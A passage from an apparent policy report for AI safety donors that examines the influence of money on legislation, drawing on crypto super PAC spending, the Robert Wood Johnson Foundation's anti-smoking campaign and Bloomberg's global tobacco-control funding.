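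He thinks the data support only the simpler claim that public opinion as a whole and business groups both predict which policies pass, with no statistically clear difference between them. The data can't show how much influence billionaires have, because the "affluent" in these studies are households that earned about $155,000 in 2022 dollars, roughly what two schoolteachers might make in Bakersfield, California.

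### Quiet politics

Business may have more influence on some issues than on others, and an average across issues would hide the difference. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gets its way when few voters are paying attention and loses much of its advantage when many are.

Culpepper's main case was the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide whether managers can stop an outsider from buying their company, so managers care about them intensely, while almost nobody else does. He found that managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. They lobbied, but they also benefited because politicians deferred to their expertise on a technical subject, governments handed the drafting to committees full of business representatives, and journalists had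 little reason to challenge the result. But voters understood executive pay and were angry about it, so politicians could gain by opposing managers on that issue.

The 98 lobbying issues give Culpepper's claim only indirect support. More publicized issues were not significantly more likely to see policy change, but the claim is about who wins, and publicity could help business lose without producing a new law. The study also found that prominent issues attracted more lobbying resources, so a safety donor who publicizes an issue could bring in new opponents as well as new supporters.

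If Culpepper is right, a donor with far less money than the industry should spend it on drawing public attention to the issue, because the industry is strongest in quiet lobbying. But this works only if the public then sides with the donor.

### A formula for a lopsided fight

Economists often describe contests like this with a formula that goes back to Tullock's work on lobbying. Let x be what the advocates spend, y what the industry spends, and b the tailwind that advocates get from public opinion. Their chance of winning is then

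p = bx / (bx + y).

If b is 1, public opinion helps neither side. If b is 10, each dollar the advocates spend has the same effect as ten of the industry's. When the industry outspends the advocates ten to one, the advocates win 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9% of the time, if b is 1, and 10 / (10 + 10), or 50% of the time, if b is 10.

| Advocates spend | Industry spends | Chance of winning if b = 1 | Chance of winning if b = 10 |
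|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 17% | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 33% |

The first units of spending raise the chance of winning the most. When b is 1, going from one unit to two adds about 8 percentage points, while going from ten to eleven adds about 2. A donor can therefore improve a neglected cause's chances a lot while spending far less than the industry. The bottom row is discouraging, though, because the industry can respond by doubling its own budget.

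A high b is harder to get than good polling. Most people may support AI regulation when a pollster asks, but if few would change their vote over it, politicians can ignore them and b may be barely above 1. Culpepper in effect argues that b depends on attention, so money can change b as well as x, and the industry can also spend to lower b.

The formula leaves out the advantage that existing policy has. A crude way to add it is to multiply the defenders' spending by some number s. Most of the 98 lobbying issues had fairly evenly matched sides, and about 41% saw some change within four years. If both sides spent equally and no outside events favored change, that rate implies an s of about 1.4, meaning that each dollar the defenders spent counted as much as roughly $1.40 from the challengers. The formula also ignores the president's influence, and it gives advocates who spend nothing no chance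 of winning, though a scandal can sometimes bring about the change they want without any spending.

### Fights that never happen

The formula's biggest omission is deterrence, when lawmakers avoid a fight because they expect to be punished for it. It can't estimate the odds for a bill that was never introduced.

Suppose a legislator would gain g from championing a bill, in votes, reputation or satisfaction. She thinks there is a probability q that a super PAC will target her, which would mean a loss of h. If she is calculating, she goes ahead only if g > q × h. The super PAC can deter her without beating her or even spending money on her, as long as it makes q × h look bigger than g. The same money can deter hundreds of legislators at once because none of them knows who will be targeted.

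*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models this idea. Interest groups in the model win support partly by threatening to fund a candidate's opponent, so the contributions researchers can see reflect only part of the groups' influence. This offers an answer to Tullock's puzzle, since a group spends nothing on a threat that works. It also means that studies of contributions and votes could find no effect even if the money were very powerful.

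AI companies and their critics both have in mind the 2024 campaign by Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Its main backers were the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and two sister committees spent about $130 million on congressional races, and very little of their advertising mentioned crypto. They spent around $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat who had never made crypto a major subject and who came third in California's Senate primary. They spent about $40 million more in Ohio, where the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, a leading critic of crypto, lost his seat.

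Later events are at least consistent with deterrence. In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which most of the industry wanted and which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for it, including Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin. Fairshake's network had supported each of them with about $10 million, so rewards may have mattered as much as threats.

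The election results are weak evidence that money wins races. Fairshake's candidates won about nine times in ten, but many were in safe seats, and anyone can get a high win rate by backing favourites. Porter was behind Adam Schiff before the adverts began, and Schiff also spent heavily to promote a Republican as his November opponent. Brown lost by under four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven, so $40 million may have tipped that race, but nobody can show that it did.

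The votes in Congress are not conclusive either. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats voted for a broad crypto bill that the industry supported. In July 2025, after Fairshake had spent most of its money, 78 voted for a similar one. That is a small increase for so much spending, although Porter had lost before the first vote, so some members may already have been frightened. Senate Democrats also blocked the GENIUS Act once in May 2025 and obtained changes before letting it through, which terrified members probably wouldn't have done. By then the industry also had a supportive president, who may explain the votes better than the super PAC does.

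A better test would compare lawmakers who were vulnerable to a primary challenge with similar ones who weren't, and see whether the vulnerable ones said less about crypto after Porter's defeat. Even then, the result might not apply to AI. Few voters cared about crypto rules, so a legislator gave up little by dropping the subject. Crypto's critics also had no super PAC of comparable size that could promise to defend the people Fairshake attacked.

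## What did foundation money add to the American campaign against smoking?

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the largest American philanthropy devoted to health in the 1990s, spent nearly $700 million between 1991 and 2009 to reduce smoking. During those years states raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in many workplaces, the tobacco companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion, and Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over their products. It is unclear how much the foundation's money added, because smoking began to decline decades before the foundation got involved, and lawyers, officials and volunteers did much of the work. Philanthropists nonetheless often cite the campaign as one of their greatest successes.

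### The movement before the money

In 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The argument against smoking changed in 1972, when a later Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, suggested that smoke might also harm nonsmokers. Arizona restricted smoking in public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed the first comprehensive indoor smoking law in 1975, according to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*. By 1978 a tobacco industry study had concluded that the nonsmokers' rights movement was the industry's greatest threat.

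That movement had very little money. Concerned citizens supplied most of it, and by 1992 more than 500 municipalities had passed rules protecting nonsmokers, according to Bridgespan (2017), a consultancy that advises nonprofits. *Charities Try to Snuff Out Smoking* (Marchetti, 1996) reports that Action on Smoking and Health, which had helped to end cigarette adverts on television and smoking on domestic flights, had a budget of $1.2 million and relied mainly on small donations.

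Olson's formula can account for such groups, even though his theory seems to predict that they would never form. Someone who works all day in a smoky office gains a lot from a smoking ban, and a few dozen people at a council meeting can get one passed. Few AI safety rules would benefit an individual voter as immediately or be as easy to win.

In 1988 California's voters approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and set aside a fifth of the money for anti-smoking education. The tobacco industry spent about $21 million trying to defeat it. The tax funded advocacy through compulsory payments, and Olson thought compulsion was one of the two ways a very large group could overcome free riding. It also gave California's campaigners a budget that didn't depend on any donor.

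Susan Stuntz, a senior vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying body, planned to tell executives in 1992 that the adverts bought with the tax were a smaller problem for them in California than the network of local campaigners the money had created. White, Bero and colleagues report in *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST* that they found the text of her speech among the industry's internal documents. ASSIST was a programme that the federal National Cancer Institute launched in 1991 to pay for similar networks in 17 states, and Stuntz thought it could repeat California's experience in all of them.

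### What the foundation paid for

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was doing little about smoking when Steven Schroeder became its president. Some of his board feared controversy, and others pointed out that the foundation knew nothing about tobacco. Schroeder told Marchetti that he won them over by showing that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that 3,000 children took it up each day.

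The foundation started by committing $5 million in 1992 to research on which policies reduce smoking. Frank Chaloupka, an economist with one of the grants, showed that higher prices reduced smoking among teenagers and young adults, which gave campaigners their main argument for raising taxes. John Slade, a doctor, searched patents, court papers and industry newsletters for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug. The FDA drew on his work for its August 1996 rule claiming authority over nicotine.

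These examples come from the *BJS Tobacco Report* (2013), a review of the foundation's record by the historian Benjamin Soskis. He wrote it for the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, later one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

In 1993 the foundation launched SmokeLess States, which paid for coalitions of health groups. The first grants went to 19 states, most of which had no money from ASSIST or the American Cancer Society, and the programme eventually reached 48. Published totals for the programme range from $88 million to $104 million. From 2000 the coalitions had to work only on changing policy, mainly higher taxes, smoke-free laws and insurance coverage for people trying to quit. Tax law stopped the foundation from paying for lobbying, so the foundation required the coalitions to raise matching money that they could use to lobby.

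The foundation's other large creation was the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, which was meant to be a counterweight to the Tobacco Institute. The foundation gave it $20 million in 1996, $50 million in 1999 and a final $14 million. Now called the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, it later worked on Michael Bloomberg's global anti-smoking programme. Matthew Myers, the campaign's president, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005) that his staff could tell any state within an hour how a proposed tax rise would affect youth smoking, revenue and health costs.

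The Campaign's annual budget was then about $15 million, of which the foundation supplied roughly $10 million. The tobacco companies spent $12.5 billion on advertising and promotion in 2002, or as much every three weeks as the foundation spent in 19 years. The political mismatch was large, but smaller than that comparison suggests, because the companies' money went mostly to price discounts on cigarettes, not to lobbying.

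### How the industry fought back

The tobacco companies could keep lobbyists in a state capital but not at 500 town councils, so they pressed states to preempt local smoking rules, often by passing a weak state law that no town could exceed. At the peak in the 1990s, more than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption, and 23 still did in 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. Preemption also slowed progress at the state level, because states have often acted only after enough of their towns had done so, as *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* points out.

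In 1994 five big tobacco companies backed Proposition 188 in California, which would have replaced local smoking rules, many of them stronger, with statewide restrictions. The California Wellness Foundation gave $4 million to a nonprofit advertising agency to tell voters what the measure did and who supported and opposed it. The adverts took no position, which helped keep them within the limits on foundation lobbying. Voters rejected the measure by more than two to one. This is probably the clearest case of an anti-smoking donor funding work that mattered, since the measure's appeal depended on voters not knowing who was behind it. But the big health charities and the state's doctors also opposed the measure, and it might have failed without the adverts.

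The SmokeLess States coalitions also achieved some of their most concrete results on preemption. Eight of them blocked preemption bills, and four states fully or partly repealed existing preemption laws.

The companies also buried ASSIST's state offices in requests for documents, accused staff of using public money for illegal lobbying, and sued some of them. For *Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control*, Bialous, Fox and Glantz (2001) interviewed the project managers in all 17 ASSIST states. The industry had filed formal complaints in only four, but managers in 11 reported some self-censorship in their policy work. The complaints cost the industry little money and, much like the super PAC threats of recent years, frightened people who had not been targeted. ASSIST's staff were public employees and their partners, but any charity unsure where education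 ends and lobbying begins is vulnerable to the same tactic.

### Hiding the sponsor

By the late 1980s the public distrusted tobacco companies so much that the companies needed other people to speak for them. R.J. Reynolds organised local smokers' rights groups, and in 1993 Philip Morris created the National Smokers Alliance and provided almost all its funding. These were front groups, which present themselves as independent while serving a sponsor they hide or play down. *'To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts'* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2014) reports that the groups failed to stop local smoke-free laws and that the companies phased them out.

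A smokers' rights group could not easily hide its tobacco funding, because anybody could guess who would pay for one. Get Government Off Our Back, which R.J. Reynolds set up in 1994, hid its funding better. Its literature was about government in general, and it presented itself as a grassroots movement against waste and needless rules. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) reconstructed its history from about 200 documents, most of them internal papers that lawsuits had made public.

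That February the FDA had announced that it meant to regulate tobacco as a drug, and in April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had proposed limits on smoking at work. A public relations firm suggested the coalition to Reynolds in October. The first list of members included tobacco growers and wholesalers. By 1995 the organisers had replaced it with a list of 39 national organisations that had no obvious connection to cigarettes, among them the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Rifle Association. At least 18 of the 39 had received tobacco money, and three more were offshoots of groups that had.

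The coalition held rallies in 12 states in March 1995. Reynolds' lobbyists used them to reach state legislators, some of whom may not have known they were dealing with a tobacco company. Several signed a resolution calling for a freeze on new regulation, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in nearly the same words, though Apollonio and Bero found no evidence that the similarity was deliberate. The coalition also argued that big companies welcome regulation because it drives out small competitors, and critics now make a similar argument about Anthropic.

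Apollonio and Bero judged the coalition an unqualified success that helped to derail both the FDA's and OSHA's plans. The dates don't fit that judgment well. The FDA issued its rule in 1996 anyway, after Reynolds had lost interest in the coalition, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2000 after the industry sued. OSHA didn't withdraw its proposal until December 2001, and it had more than 115,000 public comments to deal with, most of them solicited by the industry. Apollonio and Bero acknowledge that company documents and press reports cannot settle how much the coalition influenced either outcome.

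The secrecy is better documented. Neither journalists nor opponents seem to have investigated the coalition at the time, although its first press release named tobacco growers among its members. A donor could do a lot of good for little money by paying reporters and researchers to trace such groups.

### The quarrel over the 1997 settlement

Lawyers dealt the industry its biggest blow. In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for what it had spent on treating poor smokers, and by October 1996, 16 states had sued. Many hired private law firms that would be paid only if they won. The firms therefore had a strong financial incentive to beat the industry, and no philanthropist had to pay them. They eventually earned billions of dollars. The states also had better evidence than earlier plaintiffs. Papers leaked from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1994 showed that its lawyer had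 privately called nicotine addictive in 1963.

The companies offered to negotiate. Myers, then the National Center's vice-president, joined the talks alongside the state attorneys general, and by many accounts the White House used the Center as its representative. In June 1997 the negotiators announced a deal. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and accept some FDA regulation. In return, Congress would protect them from class actions and from punitive damages for their past conduct.

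Many campaigners were furious that anyone from their side had negotiated. They thought the industry was close to losing in court, and that the deal would limit the movement's strongest tool, lawsuits, just as the documents were making them effective. Supporters replied that the marketing limits and FDA powers would save lives immediately, and that Congress was unlikely to impose as much if the companies fought it.

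The division was partly between groups with large funders and groups without them. The National Center had started with a $33 million commitment from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, health charities and other donors. Doctors Ought to Care, which ridiculed cigarette brands and picketed sporting events, had an annual budget of $45,000 to $150,000, and the foundation had turned it down twice. In 1996, before the talks began, such groups complained to Marchetti that foundations preferred cautious education campaigns. An official at Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights asked where anyone could go if the foundation, the "only game in town", said no.

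The foundation's money had therefore helped determine who spoke for the movement. The Center had staff, contacts and credibility in Washington, but no mass membership that could approve or reject the terms. This made it easier for the Center to negotiate a deal but harder to persuade everyone else to accept it. Money doesn't explain the whole split, though, because two insiders, former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and former FDA commissioner David Kessler, also demanded tougher terms.

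The deal needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's version raised the price to $516 billion and removed most of the legal protection the companies had bargained for. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million, twice the grant that had founded the National Center, on adverts presenting the bill as a tax on working people. In June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate on the bill, three short of the 60 it needed.

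That November, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement instead. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, stop using cartoon characters and cut back advertising aimed at young people. The agreement also closed the Tobacco Institute, made the companies' internal documents public and created the American Legacy Foundation to run anti-smoking adverts. But it gave the FDA no power over tobacco and didn't require states to spend the money on reducing smoking.

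According to Soskis, most of the movement saw the settlement as a major disappointment. The opponents of the 1997 deal were right that the companies would pay large sums without getting immunity from lawsuits. But the FDA did not get the authority the companies had been ready to accept for another 11 years. The deal might have failed anyway, since Congress was free to rewrite it and did.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids spent the next decade working with many other groups for a law that would let the FDA regulate how companies make, market and sell tobacco products. Congress passed one in 2009, which also required stronger warning labels. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it, while R.J. Reynolds and other rivals complained that limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead. The advocates had sustained the campaign until they could win, but they did so against a divided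 industry.

### How much credit belongs to the foundation?

Smoking among high school students rose from 27.5% in 1991 to nearly 35% in 1995, while the foundation was making its first grants. By 2007 it had fallen to 20%, and the adult rate, which had stalled in the early 1990s, had fallen to 19.7%. If the adult rate had stayed at its 1990 level, there would have been 11.4 million more smokers in 2009.

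The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to assess its work. The evaluators concluded in the foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) that they could not work out how much credit the foundation or any other leading funder deserved, so they assessed what all the groups had achieved together. They compared the task to working out how much of a football team's score belongs to the coach.

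Chaloupka (2011), in *IMPACT*, used a model of how policies affect smoking to estimate how many fewer people were smoking in 2010 because of policy changes since 1993.

| Policy change | Fewer smokers in 2010 | Main force behind it |
|---|---|---|
| State and federal tax rises | 2.4 million | Legislatures, ballot campaigns and state coalitions |
| Price rises from the 1998 settlement | 1.3 million | State lawsuits |
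| State smoke-free laws | 1.7 million | A movement that began with local volunteers |
| All three combined | 5.3 million | |

The figures do not sum exactly because the policies overlap. Chaloupka also estimated that the changes had prevented about 60,000 deaths by 2010 and would prevent 2.1 million by 2063 if the policies lasted. He left out local laws and advertising campaigns, so he thought the totals were probably too low. He had received grants from the foundation, but his work is not the only evidence linking price to smoking.

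The foundation's best claim to credit is on cigarette taxes, because it paid for both the research and the coalitions that used it. During SmokeLess States, 35 of the states with coalitions raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of about 51 cents a pack. However, states also raise cigarette taxes when they need revenue, as many did in the early 2000s. The evaluators couldn't link the foundation's funding to any particular law. They found only that the total number of state laws rose along with the foundation's support for the coalitions, and a change in public opinion could easily have caused both. Federal money makes the foundation's effect even harder to isolate. According to the National Academies, by the mid-1990s every state had some funding for tobacco control from either ASSIST or a similar federal programme.

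Some accounts are much more confident. The evaluators calculated that the foundation had invested $29 for each potential year of life saved, but they divided one donor's spending by the results of everybody's work. The American Legacy Foundation alone had an annual budget of $160 million, enough to match the foundation's entire $700 million in under five years. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* credits the foundation's money with hastening smoking bans on aeroplanes and the Synar Amendment, a federal law that made states prohibit tobacco sales to minors. But Congress had ended smoking on almost all domestic flights by 1990, before the foundation's programme began, and it passed the Synar Amendment in 1992, the year the first research grants were approved.

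Soskis found that the foundation's evaluations made strong claims but rarely showed how a grant had led to a law or examined what would have happened without the grant. He also found that independent histories of the tobacco fight barely mentioned philanthropy. This is partly because one standard history came out too early to cover the foundation's main programmes, and a book on California was co-written by Stanton Glantz, a leading critic of the foundation. Still, historians did not find that they needed the foundation to explain why the industry lost.

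Perhaps the best evidence that steady funding mattered is a 1993 draft briefing in which a Philip Morris executive complained that anti-smoking groups used to spend their time raising money for salaries and overheads, and could attack the industry only with what was left. Now that ASSIST covered those costs, the executive said, the groups could use all their own money to fight. The executive was describing federal funding and may have been exaggerating the threat to impress colleagues, but foundation grants paid for the same kinds of things in states that ASSIST didn't reach. On this evidence, the foundation probably made the movement larger, better informed and quicker to win, though it didn't start the decline in smoking or the lawsuits that did the industry most harm.

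The foundation began winding down its tobacco work in 2003, when a new president shifted the focus to obesity. Many of the coalitions faded after their grants ended, and the Campaign had to look for other donors because it had never built much of a fundraising operation. The adult smoking rate levelled off for several years and then fell again, to under 12% by 2022, which suggests that the taxes and smoking bans could keep working without the organisations that had fought for them. Enforcement agencies were more vulnerable than these policies. In 2025 the federal government abolished its main office on smoking and health and removed the leadership of the FDA's tobacco centre (Global Tobacco Index, 2025).

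## What did Bloomberg's money achieve against tobacco companies abroad?

As the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was winding down its tobacco work, Michael Bloomberg, who had made his fortune selling financial data and was then mayor of New York, began funding a campaign that would cost more than twice as much. By June 2025 he had spent $1.6 billion on tobacco control, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies (2025). Most of it went through the Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use, which he launched in 2007 to get low- and middle-income countries to adopt stronger tobacco laws.

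Many governments did act, but they had already promised to under a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005. By 2020, 181 countries and the European Union had ratified it. Because the treaty was already in force, it is hard to tell what Bloomberg's money added.

### How the programme works

The treaty is long, and its rules range from smuggling to the contents of cigarettes. In 2008 the WHO, with Bloomberg's support, introduced a shorter list of measures called MPOWER: Monitor tobacco use, Protect people from smoke, Offer help to quit, Warn about the dangers, Enforce bans on advertising and sponsorship, and Raise taxes. The WHO grades each country on each measure, so a health minister can see what the country lacks.

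McInerney (2018) reports in *The WHO FCTC and global governance* that this selection worried some of the treaty's member governments and its secretariat. He nonetheless calls the money from Bloomberg and the Gates Foundation, the programme's second funder, essential to the treaty's success, because many treaties achieve little for lack of funds.

*Epidemiological accountability* (Reubi, 2018), a sociologist's study of the Initiative from the inside, describes three tiers. Experts at the two foundations set the strategy and divide the money. A few partners, including the WHO, Johns Hopkins University and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, provide training and legal advice and pass on small grants. Local campaigners and government agencies then work to get laws passed and enforced. *Achievements of Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use Hailed*, an early tally by Vital Strategies, another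 partner, reports that the programme had awarded 500 grants worth $100 million in 70 countries.

Bloomberg supervises its grantees unusually closely. They write monthly reports, take calls from their funders as often as twice a week, and log each visit to a member of parliament. They get the next instalment only if they meet agreed milestones. One grant administrator told Reubi that traditional donors write a cheque and ask what happened a year later, whereas "Bloomberg are sitting in our laps all the time".

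Reubi and Virginia Berridge found in *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* that the Initiative also deliberately bypassed the treaty's institutions and, where it could, national governments. One of the Initiative's experts explained that it preferred to fund independent groups because of official bureaucracy and "the slowness in getting things done". A single donor could choose six measures and start paying for them while 180 governments were still negotiating guidelines. But the people choosing the priorities answered to Bloomberg and Gates, and the treaty's members could not overrule them.

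### How large was the money?

Bloomberg's spending averages about $80 million a year. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, takes in that much in less than a day. It reported revenue of almost $38 billion for 2024. That revenue shows how much the company could spend if a law threatened its sales, not how much it budgets for lobbying.

Bloomberg's spending looks larger beside that of governments. In the mid-2010s the WHO estimated that governments collected more than $250 billion a year in tobacco taxes and spent about $1 billion on tobacco control, with only about $100 million of that coming from poorer countries. The Gates Foundation's *Tobacco Control* puts the foundation's commitments at $498 million since 2008, so Bloomberg and Gates together were spending about as much as all the governments of poorer countries combined. In much of the world, theirs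 was close to the first money spent against the tobacco industry, and so probably the most influential.

Relying on Bloomberg's money also made the work fragile. *The FCTC Turns 10*, a review of the WHO tobacco control treaty's first decade, called the funding critical but warned that it was never meant to last, and urged countries to set aside tobacco tax revenue to replace it.

### What changed in the law

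In 2007, nine countries required graphic health warnings on cigarette packs. By 2025, 110 did, according to PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), a summary of a WHO report that Bloomberg helped to fund. Seventy-nine countries had comprehensive smoke-free laws and 68 had full advertising bans. At least one MPOWER measure was in place at the WHO's recommended standard in 155 countries, and four had all six: Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Türkiye. Rich countries outside the programme, such as the Netherlands, were moving in the same direction.

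Tobacco taxes have lagged badly. Only three countries have raised them to the recommended level since 2022, and 134 have failed to make cigarettes less affordable. Economists generally consider tax the most effective of the six measures. A health ministry can often order new warnings at little cost to the government, but a tax rise needs the finance ministry and angers smokers immediately. Donor money seems to have worked best where there was the least political resistance.

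Passing laws also doesn't guarantee fewer smokers. *Closing the Harm Reduction Gap* (2026), an editorial that favours offering smokers safer nicotine products, notes that Türkiye has a perfect MPOWER score but an estimated 31.1% of its people still smoked in 2024.

### How many lives, and whose achievement?

Bloomberg Philanthropies says the laws its partners supported have saved an estimated 35.2 million lives. *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies* (Lyle and Hendrie, 2024), the best peer-reviewed comparison, estimates that the measures countries adopted between 2007 and 2020 would lead to 81 million fewer smokers and 28.3 million fewer deaths.

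| Measure | Countries that reached the top standard and kept it, 2007–2020 | Share of estimated deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-free laws | 53 | 17% |
| Help to quit | 20 | 6% |
| Pack warnings | 89 | 53% |
| Advertising bans | 45 | 15% |
| Higher taxes | 26 | 10% |

These averted deaths are estimates from a model that starts with the number of smokers in a country, assumes that a policy will eventually cut it by a certain percentage, and assumes that smoking would have killed a fixed share of the people who no longer smoke. The percentages are 40-year effects, so most of the averted deaths would otherwise have happened in the coming decades.

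The result depends heavily on a few assumptions. Most of the evidence on pack warnings comes from rich countries, and the model doubles their effect in poorer ones on the theory that smokers there know less about the risks. The assumption that India's warnings will reduce smoking by 16% alone accounts for 5.7 million averted deaths, a fifth of the world total. The model also counts about a million averted deaths in the United States from warnings that regulators issued in 2020 but tobacco companies held up in court for years. The United States has not ratified the treaty and was not a target of Bloomberg's programme abroad.

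Lyle and Hendrie estimated the effect of the policies, regardless of who paid for the campaigns behind them. Bloomberg's figure covers five more years, but it is larger than their total for the whole world, which leaves little credit for governments that would have acted anyway. Reubi describes how the Initiative comes to claim so much credit. In its presentations, it lists the money spent, then the grantees' activities, then the lives saved, and takes the links between them for granted. He warns that such numbers tend to be too high because grantees have reason to over-report and several funders can claim the same lives.

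Researchers disagree even about the treaty's effect. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) estimated that ten years after ratification there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than each group of countries' earlier trends implied, with a plausible range of 0.4 million to 47.6 million. Smoking among the young fell about twice as fast in the 23 countries that also raised taxes sharply. But *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019), which covered 71 countries and over 95% of the world's cigarettes, found no significant change in the rate at which consumption was already falling.

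The studies differ partly because Paraje and colleagues left China out of their global estimates. Smoking among people under 25 in China rose from 10.7% at ratification to 13.1% a decade later. Bloomberg's partners helped Beijing and Shanghai with smoke-free laws, but state-owned companies sell most of China's tobacco, and a donor has much less leverage when the government owns the industry.

Neither study separates the donor's effect from the treaty's. That would require comparing countries that received grants with similar ones that didn't, which is difficult because Bloomberg chose where to work partly by how many smokers a country had. Probably the treaty supplied the commitments, and the money raised the chance that somebody would draft the bill, brief journalists and keep pressing the minister. The global smoking rate fell from 22.8% in 2007 to 16.4% in 2023, but in most countries smoking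 among young people had peaked before the country ratified the treaty.

### Paying for the defence

Bloomberg's contribution is easier to see in legal disputes. Investment treaties let a foreign company sue a government before private arbitrators if a law damages its business. In 2010 Philip Morris International used one to sue Uruguay, a country of about 3.4 million people, over large graphic warnings on cigarette packs and a rule limiting each brand to a single version. Like a super PAC's attack on one legislator, the suit was also a warning to others, because it showed small countries how much they might spend on legal fees if they passed a strong tobacco law.

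Bloomberg and his partner organisations backed Uruguay's legal defence against Philip Morris. Uruguay won in 2016, and the arbitrators ordered the company to pay part of Uruguay's costs. In 2015 Bloomberg and Bill Gates also started the Anti-Tobacco Trade Litigation Fund to help developing countries whose tobacco laws the industry was fighting (Fortune, 2016).

Australia, which had required plain packaging without logos, could afford its own lawyers. Arbitrators dismissed Philip Morris's claim in 2015 because the company had rearranged its ownership so that it could sue under the treaty. The World Trade Organization rejected other countries' complaints against the law in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020. But New Zealand had delayed its own plain packaging to see how Australia fared.

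The WHO treaty also helped in these cases, because governments could argue that they were carrying out an international obligation, but it didn't cover their legal costs. A legal defence fund is cheap compared with a global campaign, and it can encourage even governments that never draw on it.

### The charge of "philanthro-colonialism"

Critics call the programme "philanthro-colonialism", meaning that a rich American uses his money to write the laws of poorer countries. *Health Policy Without Accountability* (Morris, Bate and Snowdon, 2026) argues that Bloomberg and Gates have gained outsized influence because the WHO relies on donations that funders earmark for particular purposes, which weakens its member states' control. Vaping360's *Bloomberg Commits Another $420 Million to Tobacco Control* says that his money "buys prohibition in poor countries".

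The grants to public bodies are the hardest part of the campaign to defend. In 2021 Philippine legislators investigated the country's Food and Drug Administration for taking money from a Bloomberg-funded organisation while the agency was preparing rules on vaping products. A regulator that took money from a tobacco company in the same circumstances would cause a scandal. Bloomberg has no product to sell, which answers the suspicion that he wants to profit but doesn't explain why Filipinos should accept a foreign donor's influence over their regulator.

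Supporters can reply that the governments had already promised most of these measures when they ratified the treaty, and that their own parliaments passed the laws. The fact that 134 countries haven't made cigarettes less affordable also suggests that governments can resist Bloomberg's influence. This is a good reply on warnings, advertising and smoke-free bars, but a weaker one on vaping, because the treaty doesn't require countries to ban vaping.

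Some of the critics have financial ties of their own. Snowdon has long worked for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that has taken money from tobacco companies. Vaping360 is a trade publication that sells advertising. But critics without such ties make the same point about accountability. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, asked whether the "passions of the Gates family" were a good enough principle for running such a powerful foundation.

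### The split over vaping

E-cigarettes deliver nicotine without the tobacco smoke that causes most of the harm from cigarettes, so some tobacco researchers want smokers to switch to them. Others fear that e-cigarettes will addict teenagers who would never have smoked, and point out that cigarette companies now sell them.

Bloomberg sided with opponents of vaping. Of the $420 million he announced in 2023, $140 million was for reducing vaping among American teenagers, according to Cullip's attack on the gift, *Bloomberg's funding is damaging global public health* (2023). One of his partners, the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease, had gone further in 2020, urging low- and middle-income countries to ban e-cigarettes even though cigarettes would stay on sale.

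Bloomberg's money probably made hostility to vaping much more dominant, because he was paying so many of the organisations that advised governments, but he didn't create it. Many campaigners had welcomed low-tar cigarettes as a safer product in the 1970s and felt betrayed when the industry's internal documents later showed how the companies had behaved, so they had their own reasons to distrust the next safer product. Reubi and Berridge found that American philanthropy created full-time jobs at the WHO and American charities, while much of the work in poorer countries remained insecure or unpaid. A small group that depends on meeting a donor's milestones takes a serious risk if it publicly disagrees with the donor.

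Open dissent has come from people in more secure positions. In 2021, 15 past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the main professional body in the field, argued in the *American Journal of Public Health* that the debate was neglecting e-cigarettes' potential to help adult smokers. It is much harder to find out how many junior researchers and local campaigners agreed but kept quiet. David McCoy, a doctor and global health researcher, has accused the Gates Foundation of causing scientists to censor themselves in this way, but nobody has measured such self-censorship in Bloomberg's programme.

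Researchers who wanted to promote safer products could turn to another large patron, a tobacco company. In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year, almost exactly Bloomberg's average, to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president was Derek Yach, who had led the WHO unit in charge of the treaty negotiations. The WHO told governments not to work with the foundation. In 2023 the foundation said it would take no more tobacco money. It later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking and describes itself as independent.

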